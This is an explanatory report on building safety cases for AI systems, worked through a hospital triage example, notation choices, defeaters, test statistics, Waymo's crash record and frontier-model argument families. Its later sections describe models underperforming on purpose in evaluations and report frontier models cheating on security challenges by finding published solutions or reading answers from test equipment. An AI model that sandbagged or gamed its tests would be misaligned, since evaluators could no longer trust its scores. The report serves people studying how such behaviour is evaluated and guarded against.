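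C1 and C3 together address H1. If the software ranks 6% of critical patients too low and nurses correct half of those errors, 3% remain, which is the board's limit. C2 and C3 address each group in the same way. If the software ranks 8% of a group's critical patients too low and nurses correct half of those errors, 4% remain. The argument for each group requires C3 to hold in that group. If nurses corrected only a quarter of the errors affecting people who need an interpreter, up to 6% of the critical patients in that group would still be ranked too low.

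The author also has to justify each breakdown, because a reader who checks C1 to C5 one at a time may not notice that something is missing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and it records this justification as a "side-claim". It mainly uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, with the side-claim that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, with the side-claim that the two are similar enough.

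The hospital's step from the top claim to C1–C5 is a decomposition, which fails if the log omits a serious hazard. The log above omits the hazard that a patient arrives with a mild complaint and becomes critical in the waiting room. The hospital would need a sixth claim about how often nurses reassess waiting patients, or a reason why its existing rounds are enough. The step from C1 to E1 is a substitution, because last year's patients stand in for next year's. It depends on A1, which an epidemic could make false, and on the size of the sample. A rate of 5.2% among 1,000 patients is below the limit, but that alone doesn't establish that the true rate is below it.

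Hawkins would keep the reasons for trusting the evidence out of this core argument. An explanation of how the hospital's doctors decided which patients in E1 had been critical belongs in a separate "confidence argument", with a pointer from E1. Authors who mix the two tend to write long, rambling cases that obscure the hazards. Claims about daily operation, such as how many trained nurses work each shift, go in a third part, where the managers responsible for keeping them true can find them.

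### The same argument in two notations

A safety case can be written in ordinary prose, but most authors draw at least part of it as a diagram, using one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has separate elements for claims, arguments and references to evidence, according to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the company that developed the notation. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls these elements goals, strategies and solutions, and adds separate shapes for background information. Here is C5 in both:

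| Content | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| If the software fails, nurses rank patients by hand within five minutes | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| "Fails" means that a new arrival gets no level | Note within the claim | Context (rounded box) |
| Split the delay into noticing the failure and responding to it | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| These two stages make up the whole delay | Side-claim | Justification (oval marked J) |
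| Two trained nurses work every shift | Side-claim without evidence | Assumption (oval marked A) |
| An alarm sounds within one minute of a failure | Sub-claim | Goal |
| Nurses start ranking by hand within four minutes of the alarm | Sub-claim | Goal |
| Logs of 30 forced shutdowns | Evidence for the alarm | Solution (circle) |
| Records of 12 unannounced drills | Evidence for the nurses' response | Solution (circle) |

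In a GSN diagram, solid-headed arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows connect the goal to its context and assumptions. A strategy may only describe the step from a goal to the goals that support it. If an author puts a claim in a strategy, nothing below can support that claim, and SCSC lists this among the common errors.

The choice of notation matters less than using one consistently. Goemans and colleagues picked CAE because it is easier for newcomers. GSN is widespread in British defence, where a 2014 assessment cited by Feakins and colleagues found that three quarters of military aircraft had GSN-based safety cases. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. However, a diagram does make unsupported claims easier to see.

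Both notations let an author connect a claim directly to evidence. Adelard allows this where the step is straightforward or the intended readers understand it well, as with the alarm and its test log. SCSC allows it too but warns against "leaps of faith". Its example is a claim that a plant meets a requirement for several independent layers of protection, supported only by a reference to the plant's design. The author should explain how the design meets the requirement rather than leave the reader to work it out.

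### Finding, answering and recording defeaters

A defeater can challenge a claim or the reasoning behind it. A rebuttal gives evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why it doesn't support the claim. SCSC gives the example of a driver who seems to be breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. If the car is on a private road, its speed is still 80, but the conclusion no longer follows.

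Hawkins wants authors to search for defeaters after every level of the breakdown, while they can still change the design, instead of leaving the search to a reviewer at the end, as many organisations do. Hawkins also wants them to concentrate on doubts serious enough to defeat the case. For the insulin pump, Hawkins asks whether the design document matches the manufactured pump, whether someone might modify the pump, whether hospital staff will follow the user's guide, and whether the hazard log is complete.

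An author can respond to a doubt in five ways. The first is to rebut it, as the pump's makers do by testing that the pump is tamper-proof. The second is to change the system or the argument. The third is to add a confidence argument, for instance about how engineers compiled the hazard log. The fourth, for doubts about daily use, is to add an operational argument, such as one that staff follow the guide. The fifth is to require monitoring for signs that the doubt was justified. For the hazard log, the pump's makers use both a confidence argument and monitoring, because even a careful process can miss a hazard that appears only in use.

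In the hospital example, D1 is an undercutting defeater. The software originally read a blank blood pressure field as a normal reading, so its good result on complete records was weak evidence of how it would perform on a busy night, when nurses skip fields. Version 2.1 proposes no level until the nurse has entered every vital sign, and a nurse who can't get a reading ranks the patient by hand. The hospital then repeated the test, which produced E1. D1 is resolved as long as nurses don't enter made-up values to get past the screen, so the hospital also checks the entries for suspicious repetition.

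D2 is more serious. The software learned from five years of decisions by the hospital's own nurses, so it may have learned to repeat their mistakes. Suppose both tend to underrate women whose heart attacks cause nausea but no chest pain. The errors planted in E3 were ones that the hospital's staff could think of, and nurses may be much worse at catching the ones that the software actually makes. If the software misses 180 critical patients a year, the most that C1 allows, and nurses correct only a quarter of those errors, 135 patients stay too low in the queue. That is more than the 120 under the present system, even though every test in the table met its limit.

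The hospital can investigate by running the software silently for six months while nurses rank patients without seeing its output. At the rate in E1, this should produce about 78 real misses, and the hospital can count how many of those patients the nurses ranked correctly. The silent run tests for shared blind spots but not for over-reliance, because the nurses never see the software's suggestions. E3 tests for over-reliance but not for shared blind spots, so C3 needs both kinds of evidence. Until the hospital has both, the accountable person can approve the silent run but has no basis for letting the software order the queue.

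Organisations often record defeaters badly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things that a record should contain, which they arranged under the questions what, who, when, where, why and how. A record for D2 might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The software may miss the same patients that nurses miss, because it learned from nurses' decisions |
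| Who raised it, and how? | An emergency doctor from another hospital, on reading the description of the training data |
| When? | Version 2.1, before launch |
| Where does it apply? | The step from E3 to C3 |
| Why does it matter? | It could leave 135 critical patients a year too low in the queue, against 120 now |
| How will the hospital deal with it? | Six-month silent run. If nurses rank fewer than half of the missed patients correctly, C3 is false. Status: open. Reopen after any retraining |

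The "where" entry prevents the common mistake of attaching a doubt to the wrong part of the argument. The doubt here concerns what E3 proves about C3, not the accuracy of E3 itself, since nurses did correct 124 of the 200 planted errors. In GSN, the author would therefore draw a dashed arrow to the link between E3 and C3, and would put a cross over the link if the doubt turned out to be justified. Gohar and colleagues also want authors to keep rejected defeaters and the reasons for rejecting them, because a later change to the system can make one relevant again. They have tried their cards on two case studies but have not yet tested whether the cards help people who build or audit real cases.

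Whoever accepts the residual risk has to understand an entry like this one, not just know that it exists. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI can now draft a safety case that reads coherently even though nobody involved understands it. They propose that the decision-maker state briefly what they can explain, predict and challenge in the case, with tests to back this up, and list what they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues applied the idea to two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

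### Families of argument for AI

The hospital assumes that its software will make mistakes and argues that people will catch enough of them. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three types of argument about frontier models by what a developer using each one concedes about the model.

An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This is the simplest kind of argument, and in 2024 developers relied on it for most of their models, often without spelling it out. But it becomes harder to sustain as models become more capable. The hospital also cannot use it, because any software that can move one patient up the queue can leave another too far down.

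In an argument from adequate safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call "control", the safety case's author concedes that the model might be capable of harm but claims that the measures around it prevent that harm. The author has to show that the safeguards hold against anyone trying to defeat them, which may include the model. This category includes arguments that someone or something monitoring the model would notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it.

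In an argument from trustworthy behaviour, the author accepts that the model could cause the harm even with the safeguards in place, but claims that it will not because it consistently behaves well. The author must then show that good behaviour in tests carries over to untested situations, including those in which the model has more to gain from behaving badly.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues add a fourth family, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. They rated sixteen arguments from the four families on practicality (how soon a developer could make them), how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. No argument scored full marks on all three. The ratings date from early 2024, so they need revising, especially for practicality. A developer can combine families, for example by arguing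 inability for biological weapons and adequate safeguards for cyberattacks.

All these arguments address whether a model causes harm, but not who bears the remaining risk or who benefits. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two questions in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, from the University of York. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top level is an ethical argument based on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. It rests on a safety argument for the whole system, including its users. The safety argument in turn rests on arguments about the models inside the system, with one pattern for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models.

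The ethical argument's central claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Supporting this requires showing, among other things, that no group bears risk without any benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. This changes the meaning of C2 for the hospital. Besides keeping the error rate for people who need an interpreter below 8%, it would have to explain what those patients gain from a system that, in E2, failed them more often than average. The gain might be a shorter wait, if those patients actually get one.

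The system argument covers how people actually work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intensive care nurses, who are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to start before the prescription is written. An AI system that enforced the rule would delay treatment in such cases. The hospital's ban on lowering a level could do similar harm if nurses now move patients down to make room for someone sicker.

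BIG is more demanding than the other families, and parts of it are hard to fill in. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. The general-purpose part may also stay empty because, according to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers do not give their customers safety cases for the models they sell. A hospital that built its triage software on such a model would have to argue that the software was safe while knowing little about the model.

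### Do frontier AI cases skip steps?

Feakins and colleagues think that existing frontier AI safety cases begin too late and connect claims directly to evidence, without an argument between them. Their example of a missing argument comes from the template by Goemans and colleagues, which includes the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any seen before. Three items of evidence support this claim directly: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

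The objection is too strict as a rule about notation, since both CAE and GSN permit such links. It also rests on one claim in one template, and that template has explicit arguments and side-claims at most other levels. But the objection is right about this claim, because the step is far from obvious. All three items concern what the developer would do after a new kind of attack appeared, so the reader needs an argument that the developer would notice and react before the damage became unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues partly concede this. They list two defeaters, that harm could outpace the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, but they resolve neither.

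Both sides agree that these proposals focus on deployment decisions. Clymer and colleagues say this of their framework, though they thought developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing to train a model. Goemans and colleagues also limit their template to deployment, but say that assurance about earlier decisions matters too. They limit it because a comprehensive case covering every risk over a system's whole life "does not seem feasible today". They wrote this before the criticism appeared, but it is the closest their paper comes to a reply.

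Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN, with the top claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding others. For each danger, they call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might filter weapons information out of the training data, for example. Their evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, so the sketch shows how to lay out the argument but not whether anyone could complete it.

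The three critics also object when other researchers propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at different stages affect one another. Yet one of the critics, Habli, helped design the BIG argument, which consists of separate modules. Splitting a safety case is presumably acceptable if the author shows how the parts depend on each other.

The feasibility defence justifies less than it seems to, because even if nobody can complete a whole-life case for a frontier model, a developer can still start one at the design stage, record why it chose its training data and methods, and list the doubts it could not resolve. Starting early also leaves more ways to resolve a doubt. The hospital could resolve D1 with a change to the software because somebody asked about blank fields before the launch.

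## What test counts and operating records can prove

The hospital's triage software ranked 52 of 1,000 critical patients too low. That error rate of 5.2% is under the 6% limit, but another thousand patients might have produced 45 errors or 65. To allow for luck, a statistician calculates the highest true error rate at which a result this good would still be unsurprising. Here that is about 6.5%, so the test does not yet show that the true rate is below 6%. If the software kept erring at 5.2%, the hospital would have to check roughly 2,500 critical patients to bring that upper estimate below 6%.

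The result for people who need an interpreter is much weaker. With four errors among 60 patients, the true rate could be nearly 15%, which is above the 8% limit. At the same error rate, the hospital would need about 1,200 such patients to show that it meets the limit, but it sees only about 180 critical ones a year.

### What a clean test allows

The calculation is simplest when a test finds no failures. Suppose the software fails on a fraction p of patients and each patient is an independent draw. The chance that it succeeds on one patient is 1 − p, and the chance that it succeeds on all n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

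The 3/n bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would get through n cases without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Suppose the hospital is most worried that the software will put a critical patient in the lowest of its five levels, a rare but dangerous error. Doctors review 3,000 randomly chosen arrivals.

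| Result of the review | 95% upper bound on the error rate | What the bound allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 3,000 patients | 0.10% | 60 of 60,000 patients |
| One error in 3,000 | 0.16% | 95 of 60,000 |
| Two errors in 3,000 | 0.21% | 126 of 60,000 |
| No errors in a subgroup of 150 | 2% | 60 of 3,000, if the subgroup is the critical patients |

The reason for the last row is that only one arrival in twenty is critical, so a random 3,000 contains about 150 patients who could have suffered this error. The other 2,850 make the test larger but no more informative. If the doctors had reviewed 3,000 past critical patients and found no such errors, the bound would have been 0.1% of critical patients, or three a year instead of 60. A reviewer shown many clean tests should therefore ask how many of them could have failed.

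Stricter limits require many more cases. To show that an error affects fewer than one patient in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases without that error, which is five years of arrivals.

Engineers use the same formula for cars. ISO 21448 is a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard sets the test distance at −ln(α) divided by the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is exactly at that limit. When α is 5%, this is the rule of three. The paper adds that a team may not extend the test after a bad result, because this raises the chance of a false pass above α. Restarting the test also raises it. If a supplier tests a system exactly at the limit up to five times and reports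 only a clean run, the system has a 23% chance of passing, not 5%.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent, that they resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and that nobody changes the system. An AI developer can easily violate all three assumptions without noticing.

Test sets for language models often contain many variations on a few ideas. If a developer fills in 30 templates a hundred times each, and the model treats every version of a template alike, the 3,000 results provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 10% instead of 0.1%. Patient records have a milder form of this problem, since records of 3,000 people who arrived during one influenza outbreak show little about how the software handles poisonings.

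Whether a test resembles real use is harder to check. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* requires a separate argument that the test covers the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, for example through the choice of routes. Driving on dry roads without incident, for however many miles, doesn't support a claim that a car is safe in snow. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently in use, so even perfectly realistic questions could produce misleading results.

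The software engineer Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, stresses that this kind of inference relies on the assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. On a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the change could not have affected the failures in question.

This arithmetic does not work when someone is looking for failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in response to one typical request in ten million. A developer who sends it three million typical requests will probably see no failures. But a person who wants the help will reword the request until it works and may post the successful wording online, after which the chatbot will fail almost every time someone copies it. The test cannot bound p because there is no fixed p. The failure rate depends on who is asking and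 what they have learned. The useful evidence is how much skilled effort went into searching for failures, and how recently. Triage software has a milder form of this problem, since some patients will work out which symptoms move them up the queue.

### Why testing cannot show very small risks

Butler and Finelli explained in 1993 why testing can't show that software meets the failure rates aviation demands. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers targets between one failure in ten million hours and one in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating the stricter target with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years for a laboratory running a thousand copies day and night.

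The two NASA researchers also examined the obvious ways around this. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but they too require excessive testing. Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli found no adequate justification for assuming that the versions fail independently. The same objection applies when an AI developer uses one model to check another. If each model misses one dangerous case in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. Testing that directly would take 300 million cases, and two models trained on much the same data are unlikely to fail independently.

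Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that the work was prompted by a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. One of their results is that if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of running for another ten without failing. A long record without failures supports a prediction over about the same length of time, and predicting much further ahead requires other evidence.

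Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, still highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

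The best-known calculation for cars comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before cars went on sale.

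### What 271 million driverless miles show

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached that distance. The company, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of average human drivers on similar streets, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo counts about 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 it estimates human drivers would have had. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58. The upper bound for three observed crashes is about eight, so the human benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high to reverse the result. Waymo adjusts its figure for all injuries using a federal estimate that people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It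 doesn't adjust its figure for serious injuries, so that comparison may well understate its advantage.

Independent researchers found a smaller advantage when they counted a broader set of crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers coded 736 incidents by hand and do not think this method will remain practical as fleets grow. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, so only the crash data was checked independently.

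Results again varied beneath the average, this time by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction in the IIHS study ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, on a small sample. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. The two Austin results cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so both can be true, but someone writing a safety case for Austin in 2024 could not have relied on the national figure.

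Much less is known about deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but it covered only about 50 million driverless miles. At the national rate, about half a death would be expected over that distance, and about three over Waymo's full 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful test.

The record also fails to meet RAND's condition of no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown in front of another car and died. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million, provided the testers decided in advance to allow that many. In August 2026, after the period covered by the published figures,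 a man in Dallas died when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither description suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but a fair comparison has to count such crashes because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

People who expect Waymo to reduce deaths have evidence besides its mileage. In simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's cars also do not speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk. This is good evidence for an argument about why deaths should fall, but that argument could miss a rare kind of failure that human drivers do not have.

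Any crash count also depends on its rules for inclusion. Understanding AI describes an incident from October 2025 in which a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison omits this crash because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Both rules sensibly match the police data on human drivers, but they can omit crashes caused by a Waymo stopping in a dangerous place, which seems to be the software's typical mistake. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and nearly all the possible errors by Waymo were errors of excessive caution.

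The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the count. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, calls the claim wrong. Professional drivers are arguably the right comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data on their crashes and mileage would support that comparison across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that a modest change in the benchmark or the counting rules could decide the result.

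Comparing crash rates that use different units can also mislead. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing an operator's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate makes its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

Researchers cannot study crash rates for most other operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such studies are confined to companies that publish their mileage. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types, which can reveal unusual weaknesses but not whether crashes are rare. Tesla blacks out most of its crash reports, according to Understanding AI. The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced over 118 million driverless miles, but China publishes no crash data.

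Waymo argues in a safety case before each release that its cars are safe enough. It uses its driving record afterwards to check whether its methods work, not as proof of that claim. This order seems right, since the 271 million miles combine many versions of the software and include none driven by the next version. It also answers RAND's question about how to get the miles. Waymo began with a small service in one city and expanded as the evidence grew, so its early mistakes could affect only a few people.

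### How doubts add up

Confidence bounds account for sampling error, but a safety case can also fail because its reasoning is wrong, and each claim it makes adds another way for it to fail.

The hospital's argument depends on two measured rates. At their 95% bounds, the software misses at most 6.5% of critical patients, and nurses correct at least 56% of its errors. The nurses' rate comes from a test in which they corrected 124 of 200 planted errors. At most 2.9% of critical patients would then stay too low in the queue, just under the board's 3% limit. So the argument might hold even though the claim about the software fell short, because the nurses corrected a larger share of errors than they had to. But each bound comes from a method that is wrong up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

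Adding the doubts in this way never understates the total doubt, because the chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related. Five claims held with 95% confidence leave a total doubt of up to 25%, or 23% if the doubts are independent. To keep the total to 5% or less, the author needs 99% confidence in each claim. In a case with 50 essential claims, 99% confidence in each still leaves a total doubt of up to 50%, or 39% if the doubts are independent.

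A second line of argument can reduce the overall chance of being wrong. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and share no weakness, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Two arguments that rely on the same test data don't meet the condition of sharing no weakness, which is the condition that troubled Butler and Finelli.

### A tiny risk and a fallible argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper prompted partly by fears about particle colliders, showed what this means for very small risks. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in ten million, the figure holds only if the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

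P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

The sketch for a frontier model by Buhl and colleagues sets an objective of a risk of one in ten million a year. Suppose a safety case claims to meet it, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the yearly risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the yearly risk, which is a hundred times the claimed figure. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total. To bring the added risk down to one in ten million, the author would need to be 99.99% sure that the argument was sound, and few people could justify that much confidence in any long argument about a new technology.

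Arguments by excellent scientists do fail. One of the paper's examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

If there is a 1% doubt about the argument, the risk of disaster depends on how bad things would be if the argument failed. Safety cases rarely include an estimate of this. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and most untested products do not kill a thousand people, so a 1% doubt does not mean a 1% chance of disaster. A developer that cannot become much surer that its model is incapable of an attack can still add monitoring and a way to withdraw the model, which lower the risk in case it is wrong about the model.

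### Whether to put a number on confidence

Since doubts about individual claims add up, there are good reasons to try attaching a probability to each claim and calculating one for the top-level claim. "High confidence" may mean 70% to one reader and 99% to another. People who regularly give probabilities can also check later how often they were right. Numbers also show where more evidence would help most. Whoever accepts the residual risk is relying on the argument and could be wrong, whether or not anyone states the odds.

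Nobody has shown that the methods for calculating confidence in a safety case work. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, tested twelve published methods by altering the examples their inventors had used to illustrate them, and found that all twelve could produce implausible answers. The inventors had usually offered a single example with a sensible result, and hardly any had run a controlled experiment or compared their method with the history of real systems. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need much more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

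Such a method could mislead. Suppose it averages the confidence in the hospital's five claims. If the hospital is 99% sure of four and has no confidence that nurses correct the software's errors, the average is 79%, even though the argument fails without the fifth claim. Multiplying the figures gives zero in this case, but the author can still raise the result by merging claims or leaving out a weak one, and no formula can account for a hazard that is missing from the log.

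In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suggest making a safety case's argument logically sound and investigating its defeaters before using probabilities to judge how strong the evidence is. They do not think one number can express confidence in a case, and want the remaining doubts listed beside it. This approach would stop a collapsed argument from reaching the calculation, but it does less about the original problem of where the probabilities come from.

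In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on an argument that a frontier AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found numerical confidence hard to produce, but the attempt improved the case by exposing weak spots. To make the estimates repeatable, they had language models play a panel of experts who give probabilities, see one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Repeatable estimates are easier to audit, but similar models may agree because they share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

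For claims backed by counts, such as a miss rate, a numerical bound is useful. For other claims, a break-even point is often more useful than a probability, because an outsider can check it. If the triage software misses 5.2% of critical patients, the hospital stays within its 3% limit as long as nurses correct at least 43% of those errors. They corrected 62% of the planted errors. Nobody can say precisely how likely they are to do as well with the software's real mistakes, but the hospital can measure that correction rate next, and a result below 43% would defeat the safety case.

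## Evidence about what a model can do and how it will behave

The hospital can count its software's mistakes because its doctors can establish afterwards which patients were critical. A developer who claims that a general-purpose model could not help anyone attack a power grid has nothing comparable to count and must rely on indirect evidence, such as test scores, failed attempts to make the model misbehave, or the details of its training. Each kind supports some claims but is nearly useless for others.

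### Capability tests

Goemans and colleagues use capability tests to support an inability argument about cyberattacks. Their template leads from a possible harm to a test score:

| Step | Example | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: an attacker, a method and a target | A technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer overlooks an easier route |
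| Proxy task: a safe substitute for the attack | Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters | The developer picks challenges that the model happens to do badly on |
| Threshold | The score of a cybersecurity apprentice working without AI | The testers recruit unusually good apprentices, which sets the threshold too high |
| Test setting | The model works as an agent, with some help from a tester | Real attackers use the model in a way that nobody tested |
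| Result | The model scores below the threshold | The testers did not bring out everything the model can do |

The developer has to test at least the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. If the model scores below the apprentice, the developer concludes that it would not move an untrained person into a more dangerous class of attacker.

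A low score supports that conclusion only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one, which is called elicitation. Modest effort may be enough if the concern is an amateur attacker, who would not get much more out of the model. For a skilled attacker, the testers should refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it plan and retry, and train it further on examples of successful attacks. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and extra work brings little improvement. Even then, a hostile state may be able to get better results by training the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers don't have.

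A safety margin allows for capabilities that the testers missed. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the challenges, and better prompts and tools have raised the scores of similar models by up to half. The developer should then require a score below about 27%, because a model that scores 30% today could reach 45% with those improvements. The margin depends on the estimate of future gains, which could be too low because the people who find the best techniques may have reasons to keep them secret.

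A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main safeguard is to train the model further on correct solutions, which tends to bring out hidden abilities but can fail if the solutions are poor. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged the model unlikely to be underperforming strategically (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model and its testing made METR more confident of this.

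The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, and cheating makes capability scores hard to interpret. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 security challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing equipment. Stern warnings cut the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

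For an inability argument, an inflated score is the safer error because it overstates what the model can do. Correcting the score is riskier. If testers count every cheated pass as a failure, they may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without one. Reviewers need the transcripts because they can't tell from the score alone.

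### Why inability gets harder to show

A test puts an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails a good part of it. METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the model. If a developer had to show that this model could not carry out an attack that takes an expert 40 hours, the 12-hour estimate would not be enough, because the interval includes time horizons above 40 hours.

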